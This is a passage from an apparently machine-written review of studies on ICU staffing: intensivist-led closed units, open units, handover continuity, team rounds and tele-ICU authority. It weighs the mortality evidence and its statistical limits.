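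Levy's team compared hospitals where intensivists managed every patient with hospitals where they managed none or only shared the care, and found that the risk of death was 47 per cent higher under intensivists. A surgeon's hunch can't explain this result, because nobody in these hospitals could choose whether a patient got an intensivist. However, the hospitals were very different. The intensivists' units were larger and more often academic, and their patients were more likely to have come from another hospital. Hospitals often transfer patients they cannot cope with, so the intensivists may have been sent sicker patients.

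An invented example shows how much unrecorded illness would be needed to produce the whole result. Suppose all the patients have identical scores. Among those treated by other doctors, one in eight has an unrecorded problem that carries a 40 per cent risk of death, and the rest have an 8 per cent risk, so 12 per cent die overall. Among the intensivists' patients, one in four has the problem, so 16 per cent die. The odds ratio is 1.40, although the doctors are equally good. The unrecorded problem has to be twice as common among the intensivists' patients and make death five times as likely. A single overlooked illness probably wouldn't have that effect, but several smaller ones together might.

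### The critics and Levy's response

The Society of Critical Care Medicine immediately challenged the results, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Study questions value of ICU physicians with special training* (2008). Vincent, Marik and colleagues (2008), in *What Conclusions Should Be Drawn between Critical Care Physician Management*, a letter to the journal, called the results "probably erroneous". They argued that the database could not be used to answer the question, because sicker patients, who are more likely to die, go to large academic hospitals, where intensivists look after them. They doubted that any statistical adjustment could correct for this.

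They may well be right, but most of the studies that favour intensivists share this weakness, since they weren't randomised either and also relied on severity scores to make their patients comparable. Raschke, who trained as an intensivist and thought Levy's result was probably false, warned that doctors remember this weakness most easily when a result makes no sense to them, and should be equally careful when it makes sense.

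*Could Intensivists Be Harmful to ICU Patients Health?*, a commentary by a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, quotes the editorial that Gordon Rubenfeld and Derek Angus wrote to accompany the study. They held that the study would remain "one observation against many" until someone repeated the result and found a mechanism. That is a reasonable default, but counting studies is a poor guide here because general medical progress biases many of the earlier ones in the same direction. Levy's team compared patients treated in the same years, which removes that bias but not the problem of who gets referred.

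The database did not show how much time the intensivists spent in the unit, which matters more for understanding what makes closed units work. As The Hospitalist pointed out, it did not separate full-time intensivists from other critical care physicians. McFeely adds that some may have made one round a day and then left the patient to a general hospital doctor or the nurses. The expert with responsibility and authority for such a patient is absent most of the time. If many of the intensivists worked like that, the study provides little evidence about the full-time specialists that Leapfrog wanted. McFeely also doubts that the 123 units were typical, since there are thousands in the United States and hospitals had to pay to take part.

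Levy accepted much of the criticism. He told Today's Hospitalist that the whole study depended on the accuracy of the severity score, and that he would still want an intensivist for someone he loved. But he did not dismiss the finding. His team had also tested whether the gap arose because other doctors sent more dying patients to hospices or nursing facilities, which kept those deaths out of the hospital's figures, and found that this did not explain it.

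### How intensivists could do harm

Levy mainly suggested that intensivists do too much. Their patients had more procedures, intravenous drugs, mechanical ventilation and continuous sedation. Each of these can cause complications or infections, and mildly ill patients have less to gain from them. Levy also thought that intensivists might trust their own judgment where a standard protocol would work better, and that transfers between doctors might lead to misunderstandings.

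A comparison among intensivists only slightly supports the first idea. *Intensivists' base specialty of training is associated with variations in mortality* reports that intensivists who first trained in lung medicine performed slightly fewer invasive procedures (odds ratio 0.96). Their patients were less likely to die in the unit than those of a group with other backgrounds (odds ratio 0.69), but hospital mortality did not differ. A 4 per cent difference in the odds of a procedure is too small to explain much of a 31 per cent difference in the odds of death in the unit.

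Raschke suggests that intensivists' patients might also die more often because more doctors are involved in their care. Intensivists tend to arrive along with several other specialists, and each extra consultant could make care harder to coordinate and so raise the risk of death, even if the intensivists' own decisions were good. Raschke presents this as an example of confounding and has no data for it. If this were true, it would count against involving many doctors and in favour of giving one doctor the authority to turn some of them away.

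Patients in the 21 units that hardly used intensivists did better than predicted, which also needs explaining. McFeely suggests that small hospitals without intensivists may have turned the best of critical care research into routines any physician can follow. Methods for taking patients off ventilators, for example, do not require an intensivist at the bedside. If McFeely is right, expertise still saves lives, but hospitals can apply it through written protocols.

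### Otsu without its intensivists

The hospital in Otsu, Japan, spent nine months without full-time intensivists. Fujii and colleagues found 962 eligible admissions to its eight-bed unit before, during and after the gap. The date of admission determined whether a patient had a full-time intensivist, so the comparison avoids the problem of referral.

While the Otsu unit had no intensivist, it ran as an open unit managed by two specialists from other fields. Doctors still covered it day and night, and the remaining staff kept following a standard set of steps for critically ill patients. The unit therefore lost its certified expertise and changed who was in charge.

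The study's main measure was the hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients die in two groups. A ratio below 1 here means a lower death rate with intensivists. Compared with the months without an intensivist, the ratio in the matched patients was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.39) for the months before the intensivists left and 0.84 (0.54 to 1.30) for the months after the new one arrived. These intervals are consistent with anything from a cut in the death rate of almost half to a rise of 30 to 39 per cent. Pronovost's team calculated a relative risk of 0.71 for death in hospital, which lies well inside both intervals, so Otsu's result does not contradict theirs.

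Other measures from Otsu were no more precise. Hospital deaths had been higher before the intensivists left, which is the opposite of what the hazard ratio for that period suggests. Fujii's team also tracked 30-day survival each month. Survival rose by an estimated 4 percentage points when the intensivists left, with an interval from a 13-point fall to a 21-point rise.

The unit was too small to show reliably whether an intensivist reduced deaths. About 17.5 per cent of the matched patients died in hospital while there was no intensivist, and a relative risk of 0.71 would have reduced that to about 12.4 per cent. The study would have needed about 770 patients in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, but it had 200. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that their study had little statistical power.

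The results for sicker and less sick patients resemble Levy's. The hazard ratios favoured intensivists among matched patients with a predicted mortality above 30 per cent (0.87 and 0.70) and were against them among the other matched patients (1.22 in both analyses). All four confidence intervals include 1, so this pattern could be due to chance. The similarity is still interesting because doctors in Otsu did not choose which patients got an intensivist.

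Fujii and colleagues think the benefit of intensivists may be smaller than the early studies suggested. They cite two later studies of many hospitals, one covering 69 centres, that found no significant association between high-intensity staffing and mortality.

### A new intensivist in Van, and two wards in Pietermaritzburg

Arikan, Yeler and Esen (2024), in *Exploring intensivist involvement*, studied the opposite change at a university hospital in Van, Türkiye. Until February 2019, the daytime doctors in its 15-bed medical unit changed every month, and each specialty made its own rounds. Then a full-time intensivist took over leadership and began daily rounds with the whole team. The night rota and the ratio of one nurse to two patients stayed the same.

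In the year before the change, 38.5 per cent of 351 patients died in the unit, compared with 42.4 per cent of 469 in the year after. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.18 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56), but the later patients were sicker on both of the severity scores the hospital used. Arikan and colleagues conclude that mortality "remained unchanged", but the intensivist may have prevented deaths among sicker patients without lowering the overall rate.

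Treatment changed after the intensivist came. The share of patients who were intubated (put on a ventilator through a tube in the windpipe) rose from 37.9 to 52 per cent, possibly because the patients were sicker, the doctor was more aggressive, or both. In the year before, the unit had fed every intubated patient through a vein. Afterwards, it fed 206 of 244 through the gut, which guidelines prefer because it causes fewer infections. A count of deaths in one unit over two years is too crude to show whether the intensivist's new practices helped.

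Greys Hospital in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, ran both models at once in 2020. Between April and August, its closed unit took 126 patients without COVID-19, and 77 others went to an open unit in the cardiac ward, where their own specialists managed them and could ask an intensivist for advice. Nineteen patients died in the closed unit (15.1 per cent) and 13 in the open one (16.9 per cent). These figures give a raw odds ratio for death of 0.87 in the closed unit, with a confidence interval from about 0.40 to 1.89, so the data fit anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

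In both units, the intensivist on call decided who was admitted, and experienced intensive care nurses worked there. The hospital's researchers suggest that these shared features may explain why the death rates were so close. Patients in the open unit had no intensivist in charge of their treatment, but an intensivist had decided to admit them, and skilled nurses could spot trouble when the specialist was away.

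### Three answers in one journal

In 2017, *Intensive Care Medicine* published a three-article debate on the claim *Evidence supports the superiority of closed ICUs for patients and families*. The articles' answers were "Yes", "No" and "we are not sure".

Jean-Louis Vincent, who had signed the letter against Levy's study, argued for closed units. He cited the conversions, the pooled reviews, and a unit that had fewer cases of pneumonia from ventilators after it became a closed unit. His best argument, which doesn't depend on death rates, is that when one physician is in charge, the family hears one account of the patient's condition and staff have less to fight over. In one survey he cited, surgeons were less likely to report conflicts with intensivists when an intensivist, rather than the surgeon, had primary responsibility for the unit's patients. His evidence from families is weaker because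 it compares two units that treat very different patients. More families were completely satisfied with the staff's courtesy and compassion in a closed medical unit than in an open neurological one.

Gary Weissman and Scott Halpern answered "No" because they found no compelling evidence that trained intensivists give better intensive care. They also noted that most of the research came from North America, where there were too few intensivists to adopt the full model. They have the stronger case on mortality. The studies of units that converted and the Project IMPACT analysis found opposite effects, and each has a bias that could explain its result. But the small studies that found no significant difference do not show that open units are as safe, because their confidence intervals include large benefits from closed units.

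In the "not sure" article, Bertrand Guidet, Nancy Kentish-Barnes and Hannah Wunsch argue that procedures alone do not define an intensive care unit, since recovery rooms also ventilate patients, kidney wards run dialysis and coronary units give drugs to raise blood pressure. They stress a team from many professions that works around the clock with a shared culture of care. If patients' outcomes depend mostly on that team, changing the physician in charge may matter less than both of the other sides assume. The Otsu study is consistent with this view, since the nurses, pharmacists and therapists stayed while the intensivists came and went, but it was too small to confirm the view.

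## The same two intensivists as advisers and then in charge

If the team matters more than the physician in charge, little should change when the same doctors go from advising on patients to being in charge of them. Until August 2017, the medical intensive care unit at Seoul National University Hospital was a mandatory consultation unit, where two intensivists advised on every patient daily. In September it became a closed unit, and the same two intensivists took over primary responsibility for the patients.

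*Impact of staffing model conversion from a mandatory critical care consultation model* (Ko, Cho and colleagues, 2021) compared the 20 months before the change with the 12 months after it. Both periods count as high-intensity staffing.

| | Intensivists advising | Intensivists in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 987 | 539 |
| Average APACHE II score | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| On a ventilator | 66.1% | 70.7% |
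| Central line (a tube into a large vein) | 51.9% | 38.5% |
| Pneumonia caught on a ventilator | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Died in the unit | 35.2% | 31.2% |
| Survivors' average stay in the unit | 6.7 days | 5.5 days |

The later patients were sicker, and after adjustment the odds ratio for death was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.83). Among 100 patients like those treated before the change, that would mean about 26 deaths instead of 35. Without adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.84 (0.67 to 1.04), so the raw fall in deaths could be due to chance.

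The adjusted odds ratio may somewhat overstate the benefit. Ko's team adjusted for ECOG grade, a rating of how far illness limits a person's daily life, and the average grade rose from 3.0 to 3.3 after the unit switched to the closed model. Grading requires judgment, and the team took the grades from medical records. If doctors wrote more about patients' disabilities after the switch, the later patients would look frailer than they were. Based on the study's coefficients, the odds ratio would be about 0.7 without the rise in ECOG grade, which is still a large benefit.

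Ko and colleagues also counted only deaths in the unit. After the change, the intensivist decided when patients left, and could have lowered the count by sending dying patients to a ward. Only 0.7 per cent of patients came back within 48 hours, against 1.5 per cent before, so the intensivists do not seem to have discharged people too early. But patients sent to a ward to die would not have come back. Such transfers would explain the whole adjusted benefit only if the closed unit had moved roughly 50 extra dying patients, out of the 371 who left alive. That is hard to believe, though a smaller number could explain part of the result.

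### What else changed in September 2017

The two intensivists had the same training before and after the change, so a difference in their skill cannot explain the result. But patients may have benefited more from that skill after closure. The intensivists had seen each patient daily as advisers, but now one of them was in the unit all day on weekdays.

Suppose Ruth is ready to try breathing without her ventilator. An adviser might write this in her notes at nine o'clock, and her surgeon might read it at five, after his last operation. An intensivist in charge has the authority to start the trial at nine. If he is still in the unit at two, he can also see that she is tiring and stop it. We cannot separate the effects of authority and presence in the Seoul study.

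The intensivists also gained control over admissions. Monthly admissions fell from about 54 before the change to about 48 afterwards, and the later patients were sicker on average. Ko and colleagues suspect that the intensivists were choosing more severe cases. There is little sign that they also turned away patients who were certain to die, since the share of patients referred to palliative care within a day of admission hardly changed (8.7 per cent before and 9.7 per cent after).

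General medical progress is a smaller problem here than in Zaandam, because the midpoints of the two periods are only 16 months apart. If mortality fell as fast as it did in Dutch intensive care between 1999 and 2004, it would have dropped by 4 or 5 per cent in that time. A sudden local change, such as a new routine for preventing pneumonia, is harder to rule out, because Ko's team did not follow a second unit that kept the old arrangement.

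The intensivists gained responsibility and authority on the same day, so the Seoul result supports giving an expert both but cannot show the effect of either alone. A hospital could let an adviser change orders while the patient's own physician remained responsible for the outcome, but few physicians would accept that.

### Fewer complications in Seoul

Ko and colleagues suggest that patients did better because they had fewer complications. Pneumonia became less common even though more patients were on ventilators. The two intensivists also used fewer central lines once they were in charge, which gave bacteria fewer ways to reach the blood. That drop counts against Levy's suspicion that intensivists do too much. Their use of dialysis and tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck) stayed about the same.

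Pneumonia can explain only part of the lower mortality. At the earlier rate, about 46 of the closed unit's 539 patients would have caught it from a ventilator, and about 19 did. The adjusted odds ratio implies roughly 50 fewer deaths than under the old arrangement. Even if all 27 patients who avoided pneumonia would otherwise have died, which is very unlikely, that would account for only about half of the reduction in deaths.

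Survival improved most clearly in patients with breathing problems, whose mortality fell from 37.2 to 30.4 per cent. Ko and colleagues say that patients with heart and circulation problems also benefited, and the survivors in that group did spend less time on ventilators (1.1 days, down from 3.0). But the group's mortality rose from 35.1 to 40.2 per cent. With only 92 such patients in the closed unit, that rise could easily be due to chance.

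### One hospital with both kinds of unit

In 2006 and 2007, the same group of intensivists worked in two medical units at a large American community hospital. They directed every patient's care in the closed unit and supervised as consultants in the open unit, where each patient's own physician stayed in charge. The units had 2,602 admissions over the two years. In the closed unit, 19.2 per cent of patients died before leaving hospital, compared with 24.7 per cent in the open unit, a raw odds ratio of 0.72. The difference was still significant after adjustment for severity. Patients from the closed unit also had a shorter median hospital stay, 10 days against 12, although stays in intensive care were about the same length in both units.

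Both units ran in the same years, so general progress cannot explain the difference, and the count includes deaths on the wards. The weakness is that someone chose which unit each patient went to. Patients with a long-standing private physician, for example, may have been more likely to go to the open unit and may also have had more chronic illness. The Seoul comparison avoids this problem because it involved a single unit. Since the two studies have different main weaknesses, their agreement makes the result more believable than either study does alone.

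It is also compatible with White and colleagues' view that patients benefit when an intensivist advises daily without being in charge, since daily advice may be better than none and putting the adviser in charge may be better still. Neither study covers remote advice.

### Optional advice in King County

Advice probably helps less when the patient's physician can choose whether to ask for it. *Effect of intensive care unit organizational model and structure on outcomes* covers 1,075 patients in and around Seattle with acute lung injury (severe inflammation that stops the lungs from taking up enough oxygen). Patients in closed units had lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital than those in open units (odds ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). In the open units, consulting a lung specialist made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.20).

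This evidence against advice is weaker than it looks. Physicians probably called the lung specialist when a patient was getting worse, which would hide some of the benefit of the advice. The "closed" group also included units with mandatory consultation, so the intensivist was only an adviser in some of the units with better results.

In the Seattle project, certified intensivists covered the closed units for an average of 7.3 hours each weekday and the open units for 6.8 hours, according to a follow-up paper, *The effect of an intensive care unit staffing model on tidal volume*. So the closed units' advantage did not come from many more hours of intensivist cover, at least on average. But the open units varied a lot, and the closed units reported having more doctors and nurses available.

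The follow-up also tested one way closed units might save lives. A ventilator can damage injured lungs further by pushing in too much air with each breath. Among 759 patients still alive and ventilated on the third day, 10 per cent in the closed units received very large breaths (at least 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight), compared with 31 per cent in the open units.

Gentler breaths do not seem to explain the lower mortality in closed units. If they did, the advantage of closed units should shrink when patients who got breaths of the same size are compared, but the odds ratio for death was 0.73 before adjusting for breath size and 0.74 afterwards. Both confidence intervals just include 1, so the advantage itself is less certain in this smaller group.

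Smaller breaths may still have helped. Doctors may have given the smallest breaths to patients with the stiffest lungs, who were more likely to die anyway, and this would hide the benefit. Doctors also treated these patients before a large trial, published in 2000, showed that small breaths reduce deaths. Only 11 per cent of the closed units' patients received breaths of 6.5 millilitres per kilogram or less, close to the size in that trial, so the study had few patients in whom it could detect a benefit.

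### Routines, daily plans and teams

Intensivists might do many things more reliably besides setting breath size. Data from 29 American academic hospitals cover 861 patients on their fourth day on a ventilator. With high-intensity staffing, staff were 64 per cent more likely to pause a patient's sedation, which shows whether the patient can wake up and breathe alone. They were also 37 per cent more likely to let the patient try breathing without help, though that difference could be due to chance. Differences in preventing blood clots and stomach ulcers were small, at 8 and 10 per cent.

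Patients under high-intensity staffing were also 40 per cent more likely to receive intensive insulin treatment, which was considered good practice at the time, but a large trial in 2009 found that the treatment increased deaths. Intensivists may follow current evidence more closely than other doctors, but that helps patients only when the evidence is right.

Planning might matter more than any single treatment. Checkley, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Structure, Process, and Annual ICU Mortality Across 69 Centers*, surveyed American units, 58 per cent of them closed. Fujii and colleagues cited this study when they doubted the benefit of intensivists. After adjustment, neither closed units nor units with an intensivist in the building around the clock had significantly lower mortality. Units that reviewed each patient's plan of care every day had annual mortality 5.8 percentage points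 lower than the others (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.0). Mortality was a further 1.8 points lower with one and a half beds per nurse than with two.

A difference of 5.8 points is very large when average mortality was 10.8 per cent. A daily review is unlikely to prevent that many deaths on its own, and units that hold one are probably better run in other ways. The result for closure is also less negative than it seems, because Checkley and colleagues put closure and daily reviews into the same statistical model. If intensivists in charge hold more of these reviews, and the reviews save lives, the benefit will appear in the model as an effect of the reviews, and closure will show little effect even though it led to them.

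Daily planning, unlike closure, has been tested in a large randomised trial. *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* describes how researchers assigned 118 Brazilian units either to carry on as usual or to adopt a package of measures: a daily checklist, goals set for each patient on rounds with several professions, and reminders about those goals. Pillar reported in *Study: Brazil QI Intervention Did Not Reduce Mortality* that the package did not lower the death rate. This makes it less likely that daily planning caused the large difference in Checkley's survey. But a checklist introduced by researchers may work less well than a plan that the physician in charge makes and follows up.

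Pharmacists, nurses and therapists may also contribute to what looks like the intensivist's effect. In Pennsylvania, data on about 107,000 medical patients at 112 hospitals show an odds ratio for death within 30 days of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.93) where a team from several professions made daily rounds. The results can be set out by staffing as well:

| Arrangement | Odds ratio for death | 95 per cent confidence interval |
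|---|---|---|
| Low-intensity staffing, no team rounds | 1 (the comparison group) | – |
| Low-intensity staffing with team rounds | 0.88 | 0.79–0.97 |
| High-intensity staffing with team rounds | 0.78 | 0.68–0.89 |

Hospitals with team rounds but low-intensity staffing therefore had about half the advantage of hospitals with both. This supports Guidet, Kentish-Barnes and Wunsch, who stressed the team in the 2017 debate. But intensivists may also help, since among hospitals with team rounds, those with high-intensity staffing had about 11 per cent lower odds of death.

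A later Californian study of 60,000 patients in 181 hospitals gives less support to both ideas. It found no benefit from team care among medical patients, the group that had benefited in Pennsylvania. Surgical patients seemed to benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.79, but the interval ran from 0.62 to 1.00. High-intensity staffing was not related to mortality. White and colleagues cite a Brazilian study of 78 units that did find a benefit from team rounds, as well as lower mortality in units with clinical protocols. Unlike Checkley's survey, the Brazilian study found that the number of nurses made little difference.

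These studies mostly record whether a hospital has intensivists, plans or teams, and few record who can overrule whom. They can show that good routines explain some of the benefit of high-intensity staffing. But the same two intensivists in Seoul got better results in charge than as advisers, and routines can explain that only if being in charge let the intensivists put them in place.

### Whether the same person has to stay in charge

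An intensivist who has watched a patient for a week knows things that get lost at a handover, so if one person in charge is better than several, it might be best for that person to stay as long as possible. England is a good place to test this, because all the units in Wilcox and colleagues' survey were closed but differed in how long one intensivist stayed on duty.

Each extra day that one intensivist could stay in charge was associated with an odds ratio for death of 1.02 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.04). Units where intensivists covered several days in a row had an odds ratio of 1.11 (0.99 to 1.24) compared with units where they covered one day or less. Both estimates point towards more deaths with longer stretches, but neither is clear evidence of harm. They also make a large benefit from longer stretches unlikely. The intensivists' average years of experience made no clear difference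 either, perhaps because a few more years add little when all the doctors have trained in intensive care.

*Continuity of care in intensive care units* (Ali, Wolf and colleagues, 2011) describes the randomised trial that Wunsch cited for its findings on burnout. Five American medical units alternated between two schedules. In the first, one intensivist covered the unit for half a month at a time, and in the second, colleagues took over at weekends. Under the first schedule, 28 per cent of patients had more than one intensivist, compared with 62 per cent under the second.

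When intensivists worked without a break, the odds of death were 1.43 times as high in the unit and 1.17 times as high in hospital, though with 1,900 patients both differences could be chance. The trial compared one intensivist with another who took over the same job, so it does not show that patients do equally well when several physicians share control at once. It suggests that a hospital can change the person in charge fairly often without harming patients, if someone qualified always takes over.

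How doctors hand over may matter more than how often. In England, patients were more likely to die in units where intensivists took part in handovers (odds ratio 1.27 where they did so all week). Wilcox and colleagues think this is probably chance, since only six of the 130 units they analysed held handovers without an intensivist. They also suggest that a senior doctor may sum up a patient's condition with such authority that the doctors taking over do not challenge the summary when the patient gets worse.

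## Intensivists who watch from a distance or only at night

When the two intensivists in Seoul took charge of the patients they had been advising on, they gained authority and began spending more of the day in the unit. Other hospitals have changed authority and presence separately. An intensivist can have full authority over a patient while working from a screen in another city. A hospital that hires an intensivist for the night has an expert in the building for more hours, often without changing who has primary responsibility.

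Remote intensivists also work more like supervisors of an AI system than bedside doctors do. They follow many cases at once through data and alarms, they may not have the power to step in, and they depend on other people to notice what the data don't show.

### How a tele-ICU works

In a tele-ICU, intensivists and nurses remotely monitor intensive care patients in other hospitals. This lets a few intensivists cover units that cannot recruit their own. By the mid-2010s, tele-ICUs covered more than a tenth of American intensive care beds.

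*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (Sadaka, Palagiri and colleagues, 2013) describes a centre at a St. Louis hospital that watched a 17-bed unit in another state. Two intensivists and five experienced nurses staffed the centre around the clock. Their screens showed X-rays, scans, the hospital's patient data and live readings from the bedside monitors, and software alerted them to worrying changes. A camera in each room let them see the patient and talk to the bedside staff. The remote team's notes and orders went straight into the patient's chart.

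Suppose Ruth is in an open unit with this service, and her blood pressure falls at three in the morning. The intensivist at the centre gets an alert, turns on the camera in Ruth's room, checks her latest blood tests and talks to the nurse. What the intensivist can do next depends on how much authority Ruth's surgeon has given her. If he has delegated full authority, she orders a drug to raise the blood pressure and the nurse gives it. If he allows her to act only in emergencies, she must first decide whether this is one. If the service only advises, she has to wake him and persuade him. In all three cases, she cannot feel Ruth's abdomen or put a tube in her windpipe.

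### Full authority over a third of the patients

*Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009) compared 2,034 patients from before a tele-ICU started with 2,108 from afterwards, in six units at five hospitals in a large American health system. Local physicians delegated full treatment authority to the remote team for only 655 of the later patients (31.1 per cent). For the others, the remote team could intervene only when the patient's life was in danger.

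Hospital mortality fell from 12.0 to 9.9 per cent. After adjustment for severity, the relative risk was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.03), so the fall could be due to chance. Length of stay did not change significantly either.

The study was too small to show whether the tele-ICU failed because most physicians withheld authority. If full authority cut deaths by 30 per cent, emergency cover had no effect, and both groups of patients were equally ill, deaths among all the patients would fall by only about 9 per cent. Thomas's team would have needed more than 12,000 patients in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall.

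Comparing the patients with full delegation to the rest would not show the effect of delegation, because physicians chose which patients to hand over. In *Managed Critical Care*, a later American study, patients who received a higher level of remote intervention had 1.25 times the odds of death, which the researchers suggest may reflect how ill those patients were. Levy's study of bedside intensivists had the same problem.

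Thomas and colleagues did find a clear difference by severity of illness, with survival improving among sicker patients while the others did no better or did worse. Bedside intensivists' results also compared most favorably with other doctors' among the sickest patients in Levy's data and, less clearly, in Otsu's.

### A remote team that enforced daily goals

Lilly and colleagues (2011) got a much better result at an academic medical centre in Massachusetts. They followed about 6,300 adults in seven units from 2005 to 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, the remote team worked alongside the local doctors to enforce each patient's daily goals, check that care followed the evidence, and respond to bedside alarms.

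Hospital mortality fell from 13.6 to 11.8 per cent, a raw odds ratio of about 0.85. *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*, a review, reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.52). If 0.40 is right, about 25 per cent of the later patients would have died without the remote team, nearly twice the earlier death rate. The later patients may have been sicker, but such a large gap means the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The adjustment also covered trends over time, which are hard to separate from the effect of a service introduced partway through a study.

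Lilly's later study of about 119,000 patients in many hospitals found a benefit that was smaller and easier to believe, but still worthwhile, with a hazard ratio of 0.84 for death in hospital.

The results from the unit that the St. Louis centre watched also look less impressive once deaths after leaving the unit are counted. After the service started, deaths in the unit fell from 7.9 to 3.8 per cent, but deaths in hospital fell only from 8.8 to 6.9 per cent (odds ratio 0.76, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.0). Among patients who left the unit alive, the share who later died in the hospital rose from 1 to 3.3 per cent. Some deaths therefore seem to have moved from the unit to the wards, perhaps because patients now left the unit sooner.

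A better comparison uses records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, for 132 hospitals that adopted a tele-ICU between 2003 and 2009 and 389 similar hospitals that did not. Relative to the trend in the second group, adoption was associated with slightly lower odds of death within 90 days (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.94 to 0.98). At these hospitals' death rates, that is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

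The effect varied widely between hospitals. Mortality fell significantly in 16 of the 132 and rose significantly in nine, whereas chance alone would produce about three of each. The hospitals where mortality fell tended to be large and urban. Rural hospitals, which find it hardest to recruit intensivists, had no clear benefit (1.06, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.13).

### The TELESCOPE trial

TELESCOPE was a trial in 30 Brazilian units where no certified intensivist led regular daily rounds. The trial randomly assigned 15 units to a remote service and 15 to usual care (Ranzani, Pereira and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial on adult general intensive care*). In the first group, a remote intensivist led daily rounds by video with the unit's doctor, nurse and physiotherapist, and met the unit's leaders once a month to review its performance figures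 and plan improvements.

Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials, describes the remote intensivist's role as advisory. It reports that local staff accepted 111,901 of the intensivists' 151,723 recommendations (74 per cent), so local staff could reject the advice and sometimes did.

*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 15,230 patients. The average stay in the unit was 8.1 days with the tele-ICU service and 7.1 days without it. After adjustment, stays were 8.2 per cent longer with the service, but the confidence interval ran from 5.4 per cent shorter to 23.8 per cent longer. Ranzani and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall from 8 days to 6.5, or about 19 per cent, and the confidence interval makes a benefit of that size very unlikely.

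The result for deaths is less decisive. In hospital, 41.6 per cent of patients died with the service and 40.2 per cent without it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, about 34 of every 100 patients would die instead of 40, which would be a worthwhile benefit.

Length of stay is also an awkward measure of good care, because saving patients can lengthen it, as may have happened in Zaandam. It can also lengthen when recovered patients have to wait for a ward bed, which a remote intensivist cannot provide.

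### Lack of authority and other explanations

One reading of these studies is that advice does little unless the adviser can also give orders. Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues (2021) pooled studies to examine the effect of the remote team's authority and reached the conclusion in their title, *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay*. TELESCOPE, where the intensivists had no such authority, seems to fit that conclusion.

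But services that differ in authority often differ in other ways. Critical Care Reviews describes a range of services, from those that have authority and monitor continuously to those that give advice on scheduled rounds. If the teams with more authority also watched for more hours, comparing services cannot show whether the authority or the extra hours helped.

Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, found 26 studies. Eighteen compared patients before and after a service started, so any apparent benefit could have come from medical progress instead. Only three of the 26 were randomised, and none of those showed fewer deaths in the unit. One of the three had more deaths with telemedicine, but sicker patients were more likely to receive it, and the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for severity.

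TELESCOPE's figures are also evidence against lack of authority as the explanation. Local staff accepted three-quarters of the advice, so if the advice was valuable, some benefit should have appeared anyway. Lack of authority could still explain the result if the rejected quarter included most of the valuable advice, or if staff often accepted advice without carrying it out. Both are plausible. For example, a doctor who agrees to raise the head of a bed may refuse to stop an antibiotic.

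In ERIC, a randomised trial in Berlin, remote advice significantly improved local staff's adherence to set standards of care but did not significantly improve clinical outcomes, according to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues, 2026). With 1,462 patients, ERIC could easily have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

Other services have reported fewer deaths without giving the remote team the final say. In *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU*, the on-site physician made the final decision on treatment, and mortality still fell, especially among patients at medium or high risk. These figures are unadjusted, so they are weak evidence. Sadaka and colleagues compared two levels of authority within one unit. Local physicians had given the remote team full control of 47 per cent of patients,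 and let it handle only urgent problems and standard treatments for most of the others. The researchers report similar results for both groups but do not give the numbers.

Limited contact may explain the TELESCOPE result better than limited authority, since the power to give orders is of little use to a doctor who is not watching when a patient gets worse. The remote intensivists made no rounds at weekends or on public holidays, and they reached patients on only 68 per cent of the remaining days. Overall, they saw patients on slightly fewer than half of the patients' days in the unit.

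The pandemic also interfered with the trial. Nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after the pandemic began, and the organisers sent COVID-19 protocols and training videos to both groups of units, which made their care more alike. Officials also turned some units into COVID-19 centres after the units had been randomly assigned. Ranzani and colleagues decided not to adjust for this because a unit's performance during the trial might have influenced the officials' choice.

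Local resources probably mattered as well. An intensivist in São Paulo can recommend dialysis or a particular antibiotic, but however much authority the intensivist has, the patient gets it only if the hospital has the machine or the drug. The Medicare results are consistent with this explanation, since large urban hospitals probably have more staff and equipment to act on advice. Another explanation, suggested in that study, is that the remote and bedside teams in such hospitals may know and trust each other better.

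Poor record sharing can make the advice itself worse. If Ruth's surgeon writes on paper that he plans to operate again at noon, a remote intensivist who sees only her monitor readings may suggest feeding her at eleven. The St. Louis centre avoided much of this problem by linking its records to the hospital's in both directions. Sadaka and colleagues consider cooperation more important. They blame the disappointing results of Thomas's study and one other on how little the remote and bedside teams worked together.

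Dividing authority between two teams can also do harm. The Medicare study's researchers suggest that "diffusion of responsibility" may explain why mortality rose in some hospitals. When two teams watch the same patient, each may assume that the other has dealt with an alarm. Open units draw the same complaint, and a remote team adds one more party. The researchers had no data on what the remote teams did, so this explanation remains a guess.

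A trial could test the effect of authority directly by letting the same remote team order treatment in some randomly chosen units and only advise in the others. Pscheidl and colleagues looked for studies that compared one kind of telemedicine with another and found none. Their search for new randomised trials, which ran to September 2025, found none after TELESCOPE.

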